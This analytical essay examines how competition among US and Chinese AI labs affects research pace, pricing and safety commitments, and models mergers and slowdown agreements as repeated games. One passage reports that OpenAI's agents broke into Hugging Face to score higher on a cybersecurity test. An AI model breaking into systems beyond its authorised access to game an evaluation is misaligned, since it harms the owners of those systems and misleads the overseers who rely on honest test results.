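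Google's releases, by contrast, sped up. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted Neon as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. The run began with Argon on 30 September, after more than seven months in which Google released no proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Averaged over the nine months since Gemini 3.1 Pro, these four models amount to about one every ten weeks, which is close to OpenAI's recent rate.

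The four models also brought different amounts of progress. Carbon scored nine points more than Argon, while Neon scored one point more than Carbon and cost less to run. A lab can ship the same improvement in one release or several, so the number of releases depends on marketing as well as research.

Epoch's index avoids this problem because it measures how good the best model is, regardless of how many models are launched. Progress on the index sped up from 6 points a year to 14 in September 2024. This coincided with a new technique, as OpenAI had just released the first reasoning models. The index shows no comparable change after DeepSeek's arrival four months later.

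### Prices

Prices indicate how hard the labs compete for customers, which the step-by-step model treats as the main influence on research by evenly matched firms. Prices just below the frontier fell steeply in 2026. During the four launches in July, the cost of near-frontier performance fell by a factor of two to three in eight days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point less than Claude Fable 5 but cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. At the next performance level down, new models from OpenAI and Meta undercut Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the cheapest of its quality a week earlier.

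The pattern is less clear for the best models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it charged two and a half times as much as for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two had the same score on the index at the time. A lab in a price war would not do that. In November the prices of the best models fell. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable models to $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls considerably cheaper than before. By 17 November OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-6 Astra's successor by 20%, to the same $8 and $40, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google charged $3 and $15 for Neon.

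Prices per token can mislead, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per test task, about twice as much as Fable 5.1 had in October, even though its price per token was lower. Neon, from the lab in third place, cost $6.44. The leader was charging about four times as much for a score four points higher, so being ahead still seems to be profitable.

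Chinese labs don't always charge less than US labs. Kimi K3 launched at $3 and $15, the same prices as Neon four months later. But Chinese labs do seem to limit what US labs can charge for cheaper models, as GLM-5.2 did in July. US labs mainly limit each other's prices for the most capable models. The theory implied that a follower's exit would change the leaders' research only if the leaders avoided undercutting one another, and in November they weren't avoiding it.

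### Computing power and capital

Research spending would be a better measure of effort than releases, but the labs publish little about it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, but calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. It lists training compute as unknown for most other leading US models. Training compute also leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run, and it isn't closely tied to results. Epoch estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower.

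Listed companies publish their capital spending. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $52 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Much of this pays for data centres that serve search, cloud and AI customers, so it isn't all research. Companies also commit to data centres well before the centres open, so a jump in spending in one year may be a response to what rivals did a year or two earlier, or to what the company expected customers to want.

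### After DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed close to OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price, and anyone could download its weights. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors thought labs might need fewer chips than planned.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive, that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1's release, that o3-mini would come out in a couple of weeks, so R1 can't explain the date. But it may explain the price and the free access. On 23 January Altman announced that people who used ChatGPT for free would get o3-mini too, and developers paid 63% less for it than for its predecessor, o1-mini,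 though still about twice as much as for R1.

R1 also changed what OpenAI said about openness. On the day of the o3-mini launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, though changing this was not its highest priority. The company answered the Chinese labs' openness by releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, but it kept the much stronger GPT-5, released two days later, closed. Epoch's index puts the open model at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150. The open model also trailed the best open Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3 from July, which scored 145.8.

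The investors who sold Nvidia's shares were wrong about spending. Two weeks after R1 appeared, Alphabet announced that it would spend $75 billion in 2025, well above the year before, and it ended up spending more than that. US companies had been planning large data centres before R1, so it would be a stretch to credit DeepSeek with the increase, but the cheap Chinese model clearly didn't lead Alphabet to spend less.

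### After Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 153.5 on Epoch's index, almost four points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In early December, the Wall Street Journal and others reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, and that OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, shopping and health features and move people to improving ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and was level again with a score of 153.7. No lab can plan and train a new frontier model in 23 days. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, said at the time that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for many months and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the date. The memo shows more clearly how OpenAI moved staff from new sources of revenue to the product that Google threatened, much as a level firm would in the step-by-step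 model.

OpenAI did not compete on price in this response. It charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, and it did not release the new model's weights.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro, again much too soon to have developed it in response. Launches often come close together. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Labs can choose when to announce a finished or nearly finished model, so these clusters are good evidence that they track each other's release plans but weak evidence about how hard they work.

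### Anthropic's pause commitment

Rivals can affect how careful a lab is about safety as well as how fast it moves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan didn't name a company or country in his remark, so it's unclear whether Anthropic had US or Chinese labs in mind. The new policy is a better clue. According to Time, Anthropic said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. At the time, Anthropic was level with OpenAI and Google and several months ahead of the Chinese labs. Even without the Chinese labs, it would not have been clearly in the lead, so whether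 it met the first condition depended on its closest competitors, which are American.

This fits Amodei's case for a law that binds every US lab. It fits less well with Anthropic's argument, three months later, that close Chinese competition makes prudent testing difficult. Both could be true, since a company may worry about several rivals at once.

### US and Chinese launches compared

The two best-documented episodes suggest that OpenAI responded to a Chinese rival mostly by changing the terms on which customers could get a model, and to an American one more by trying to improve its product. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI gave free users a better model, cut the price of its small reasoning model and eventually released an open model. After Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI moved staff to its main product and raised its price.

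These are only two episodes, and they differ in more than nationality. R1 was cheap and open, while Gemini 3 was expensive, closed and backed by a company with billions of users. A cheap, open US model might have had the same effect as R1. In July 2026, US labs cut prices for near-frontier models before a Chinese launch. GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 came out between 8 and 10 July, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed on 16 July.

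OpenAI's actions after Kimi K3 could support either view. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra at a high price, and then GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, half the price of its predecessor. This moved the price of OpenAI's second-best model from above Kimi K3's to below it. But Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark, from American rivals, were also cheap, which gave OpenAI another reason to cut the price.

The labs' own comparisons suggest that they see US firms as their rivals. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed that the model scored better than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Companies choose comparisons to impress customers, but the choice still shows which product they think customers would otherwise buy.

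### Other reasons for a faster pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

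This counts against the idea that Google's burst of autumn releases came from a general acceleration, at least up to Argon. It doesn't count against rivalry, which is one possible motive for buying the computing power needed to go faster. In mid-July Google was behind four US labs and two Chinese ones on the Intelligence Index, and that could well be why it invested more. It could also have invested more because better chips had made each unit of computing power cheaper, which would have happened without rivals.

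AI-assisted research is harder to rule out for the period since then. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in late November that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Either something changed within a few weeks or the two statements are based on different standards for what counts as a speed-up.

OpenAI's data suggest a much larger change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company published its record of pretraining loss on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training. METR, an independent evaluator, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model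 size and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

Competition alone is unlikely to explain a change that large. In both the step-by-step model and Gan's, working twice as fast takes four times the resources, so working seven times as fast would take 49 times the resources. That figure is only a rough guide, because progress in those two models isn't measured by pretraining loss, but no lab's budget grew nearly that much in a year. Better methods, whether found by people or AI systems, must account for much of the change. Rivalry may have made OpenAI search harder for them.

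The acceleration also took time to show up in products, if it has shown up at all. OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose by about five points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which is almost exactly the usual rate of 14 points a year. Pretraining is only one stage of making a model, and a better base model can take months to reach customers.

Investors also put pressure on the firms. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, and OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic has since raised $107 billion through its IPO and a private placement. Pejic doubts that OpenAI could do the same on good terms, because investors would ask why they shouldn't buy Anthropic instead.

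A lab in that position has to show quick progress whatever is happening in China. But investor pressure isn't fully separate from rivalry, since investors compare labs with one another, as Pejic compares OpenAI with Anthropic and Google. The pressure could also slow a lab down. If Pejic is right that money buys better models, OpenAI might have to cut its research just when its rivals increase theirs. OpenAI, one of the three US leaders, could then fall behind for financial reasons before export controls removed any Chinese lab.

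### Why no episode isolates a rival's removal

None of the leading Chinese labs has left the race, so every episode above involves a rival arriving or catching up. The closest to an exit is Google's absence from the top of the rankings between the spring and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's main releases came further apart in that period, at intervals of 11 and 8 weeks, but the interval was also 11 weeks after Google returned. Rivals also knew that Google was preparing a new model, and Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and xAI moved up the rankings during its absence.

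All the US labs face the same Chinese competitors at the same time, so researchers have no comparison group. If DeepSeek lost its chips, every US lab would be affected, and researchers would have no unaffected lab to help them estimate how fast the others would otherwise have gone. They could instead compare labs that lose many customers to Chinese models with labs that lose few, as studies of Chinese imports did for manufacturers, but the labs don't publish the necessary figures on customers and research spending.

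US progress may also cause Chinese progress. If Chinese labs learn from US models through distillation, a burst of US progress will produce a burst of Chinese progress a few months later. Someone who looked only at the dates might conclude that Chinese competition and US effort drive each other, even if US labs paid no attention to China.

Several things also changed at about the same time. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, a few weeks after Gemini 3 set off the code red. The US government relaxed its rules on selling H200 chips to China in January, and AI systems were taking over more of the labs' programming. Any of these last three developments could have affected how fast OpenAI worked, and the published data can't separate their effects.

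## Merging labs or agreeing to slow down: how fewer firms could change the pace

The number of labs racing independently could fall even if none failed. Labs could merge into one project, or stay separate and agree on how fast to go. A merger puts more chips and researchers under one management, so it can speed up research as well as remove a reason to hurry. An agreement leaves each lab able to go as fast as before, and it lasts only while every lab prefers keeping it to breaking it.

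### One Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar examined the most extreme merger, which they call centralising. All the Western projects would merge, or every one except the leader would shut down, so that only one project trained new base models. They treat "Western" as roughly the same as American, and expect that centralising would take substantial US government involvement. They doubt that rising costs alone would leave only one project, because if AI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second project could pay for itself with half the revenue.

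If three equal labs merged, the combined project would have three times the chips of each lab, but it would work only about 1.7 times as fast because extra computing power has diminishing returns in Gan's model. It could also stop running the same experiment three times and put the best researchers from each lab on the same problem. However, it might choose to do less research, since it would have no domestic rival. If the share of its chips used for research fell to a third of the share at the separate labs, it would be no faster than one of them had been.

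Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to reduce racing between Western projects, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and the government could restrain separate labs through regulation instead. Competition also gives labs some reasons to be careful, such as customers who want safe products and rivals who look for faults in each other's systems. They weigh the gains from pooling chips against bureaucracy and the innovation that the field might lose with fewer projects.

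They also assume that the US has less reason to race the further ahead of China it is. A merger that sped up US research could then slow the pace later, when safety work is most valuable. This assumption suits one project better than several evenly matched labs, none of which could use the US lead for safety work without losing ground to the others.

China might respond to a US merger by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the US model, or trying to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A US government that had created the merged project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. Davidson and Hadshar therefore can't say whether a merger would make the US and China race more or less. They tentatively judge that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power in one organisation.

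A merger might keep China further behind by making theft harder. One commenter on an analysis of such a merger supposed that a thief would have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, or a 33% chance with each of three projects, because each would attract less effort. The thief would then have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once against the three. One of the analysis's authors replied that the government could probably give strong protection to between two and five projects.

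### Would a single project be slower?

Another commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important point, that centralising would probably slow progress "massively". Someone asked whether centralisation had slowed the US nuclear programme. Defenders of the objection answered that hardly anyone in the West had worked on an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the project showed the effect of starting work on a problem rather than merging existing efforts. That is a little too simple, because Britain already had a bomb programme, which it merged into the American one in 1943.

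They said nuclear fusion was a better comparison. In the 1960s, many groups were testing different designs. Then supporters of one design, the tokamak, argued for a single very large machine and won most of the government funding for about half a century. Progress became very slow during that time. A critic replied that fusion had first needed better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that centralisation was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. But by one commenter's estimate, about half of today's fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak, many of them from the 1960s. Governments could have funded more work on those designs much earlier.

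The fusion case makes it plausible that a merger slows research by reducing variety, but it can't show how large the effect would be for AI. That depends on where the next advances come from. Pooling chips should help if labs can keep improving their models mainly by adding chips to known methods, but if they need a new idea, several labs with different opinions are more likely to find it than one merged lab.

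In reply, one of the authors pointed out that they had listed bureaucracy and reduced innovation, but only as reasons a merger might not lengthen the lead over China. The author accepted that a slowdown could also count in favour of a merger, since it would leave more time for safety research, but didn't want to gain that time through bureaucracy that made the project less competent. Such bureaucracy would presumably slow the safety research too. In a later comment, someone who was apparently also one of the authors wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

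### Why an agreement is easier with fewer labs

Labs that stay separate could agree to slow down, but each would be tempted to cheat. Economists study when such agreements last by treating them as a *repeated game*, in which the same players face the same choice again and again.

Suppose that N equal labs agree on a slower pace, and that this is worth 1 to them as a group in every period, shared equally. A lab that secretly speeds up takes the whole 1 for one period. The others then find out and start racing, and from then on nobody gains anything. Let v be what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to a lab now. A lab that keeps the agreement for good gets

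(1/N)(1 + v + v² + ...) = 1 / (N(1 − v))

and a lab that breaks it gets 1. So each lab prefers to keep the agreement if

v ≥ 1 − 1/N

For an agreement to slow down to hold, each lab must value the next period at least 0.5 times as much as the present one if there are two labs, 0.67 times if there are three and 0.8 times if there are five. The threshold rises because a lab that cheats gets twice as much in the present period when there are two labs, but five times as much when there are five. An agreement among fewer labs is also less likely to include a lab that was never willing to keep it. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of being willing, the chance that all are willing is 81% for two labs and 59% for five.

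A "period" here is the time that a cheat has before the others respond, so v depends on how quickly they can detect cheating. Say that a lab values a payoff a year away at 60% of the same payoff now, because the race may be over by then:

| Time before the others respond | Value of the next period, v | Largest number of labs that can keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.60 | 2 |
| Six months | 0.77 | 4 |
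| Three months | 0.88 | 8 |
| One month | 0.96 | 23 |

Detecting violations faster can do more for an agreement to slow down than a merger that turns three labs into two. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that pacing is hard to sustain when rivals see a new model only after a long delay.

The formula also assumes that labs earn nothing while racing, but racing labs still have paying customers. If each of three labs would earn 0.2 per period by racing, the required v rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and if each would earn 0.3, it rises to 0.95. If each would earn a third or more, no agreement can last, however patient the labs are, because they gain nothing by slowing down together.

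### A rival outside the agreement

Now add a lab that has not joined. If it only takes a steady share of the customers, the condition stays the same, because keeping the agreement and breaking it both become less valuable in the same proportion. The agreement is in danger if the outsider can catch up while the others go slowly. Suppose that in each period there is a chance x that it does, and that this destroys whatever the labs were gaining. The condition becomes

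v(1 − x) ≥ 1 − 1/N

With v at 0.9, labs can keep their agreement as long as x is below 44% for two labs, 26% for three, and 11% for five. So an outsider can more easily break an agreement among many labs than one between two.

How soon an outsider catches up depends on how long the lead is. If Chinese labs keep their present pace, each month of delay by US labs shortens the US lead by a month, whether the delay comes from a brief full stop or a long, slight slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. With a lead of three to eight months, a delay that long would put Chinese labs in front. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would be just long enough to allow it. US labs would lose less of their lead if Chinese labs depend on American models and so slow down when US labs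 do, as tilmanr and Schaeffer suggest.

Export controls could therefore make a slowdown possible for US labs that already want one, but they don't give labs a reason to want it. If three US labs each expect to earn as much by racing as by holding back, putting the Chinese labs too far behind to compete won't slow the US labs down, because they had no agreement for an outsider to threaten. A greater fear of catastrophe, a law, or a smaller reward for being first would change their minds.

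### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic made an offer that resembles the strategy in the repeated game. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Anthropic wanted developers to be able to verify that others "globally" had slowed. The offer therefore depended on the Chinese labs as well as on OpenAI and Google.

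The idea of agreeing to slow down gained support in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

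On 28 July, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 people, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing the frontier, but did not yet ask it to slow anyone down. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported complaints that the signatories were naive about China and were asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop by itself. The prisoner's dilemma is a fair answer to the second complaint if a lab has to act alone, but not if the labs can act together.

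Amodei's September proposal has three steps:

- **Evaluators inside the labs.** Each company gives outside experts the kind of access that its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
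- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The US and its allies seek agreements with countries such as China, as far as they can verify them.

A lab can take the first step alone because doing so slows it only slightly. In the repeated game, the step helps mainly by shortening the time before rivals detect cheating. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same.

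The third step deals with the outsider, China. Amodei thought an agreement against narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Agreeing on tests before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argued that either country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is weakest on verification, which matters most in the repeated game, because missiles are easier to count than improvements to an algorithm.

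### The antitrust suit

The repeated-game condition is best known from the economics of cartels, in which firms agree to keep prices high. An agreement to slow down can legally resemble a cartel. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California, in a case called Buist v. Anthropic. The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of the main US law against restraints of trade (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They want an injunction and three times their losses. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the possible victims as paying subscribers.

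The plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei wrote that some safety talks between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies understood the legal risk and that going ahead without one shows intent.

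Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation between labs. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law discourages labs from working together on safety, and calls for clearer protection for them. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

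A joint limit on speed is much closer to what a cartel does than joint safety research is. A speed limit set by law would avoid this problem, because the labs wouldn't need to agree with each other. It could also bind a lab too impatient to keep a voluntary promise, if the penalty exceeded the gain from cheating.

### Whom a slowdown would protect

Many critics think the leading labs want rules to protect themselves. Karpf notes that Anthropic has told investors it could sell into a $30 trillion market, and asks why such a company should help set the pace. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs approval rules so costly that no generic drug can reach the market. Its main example is Amodei's support for letting the government block models that fail safety tests, which could keep freely downloadable models off the market.

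Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives some support for this. It proposed mandatory tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt small developers but not a large lab that gives its models away.

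Who gains also depends on what a speed limit restricts. If it caps how much each lab may improve per year, the leader stays the leader, and the critics' suspicion is reasonable. Another option is to bar each lab from going beyond a certain level of capability until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. The leader then has to stop first, and the others catch up. This second rule protects incumbents less, but the participating labs give up their lead over any Chinese lab that doesn't take part.

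### From the White House Accord to December

The White House Accord came eleven days after the consumers filed their suit. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that the six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could help labs trust each other's promises, but without a speed limit in the accord, they would have no agreed pace to check.

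In November Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and wanted the US to keep its export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and names three bills on chips that Amodei supports.

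Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's strategy, which is to lead the industry and set an example on safety that rivals feel pressure to follow. Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and it could set an example from second place. If that is right, Anthropic could reduce the pressure on its rivals a little without any agreement, though it would have to give up first place.

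On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The proposal would cap capability rather than the rate of progress, so evenly matched labs would wait for each other at each stage.

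Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs that had to limit perplexity would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Cartels have a similar problem when members agree on a price but then compete by offering better service. The exchange suggests that the two labs are willing to discuss a limit but don't yet have one they could check.

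The labs also didn't visibly slow down after Amodei's September essay. All three leading US labs released stronger models that autumn, while the best Chinese model fell further behind. The US labs therefore had more room to slow down than in the summer, but they didn't use it. Two months is a short test, though, and they had probably begun work on most of these models before September.
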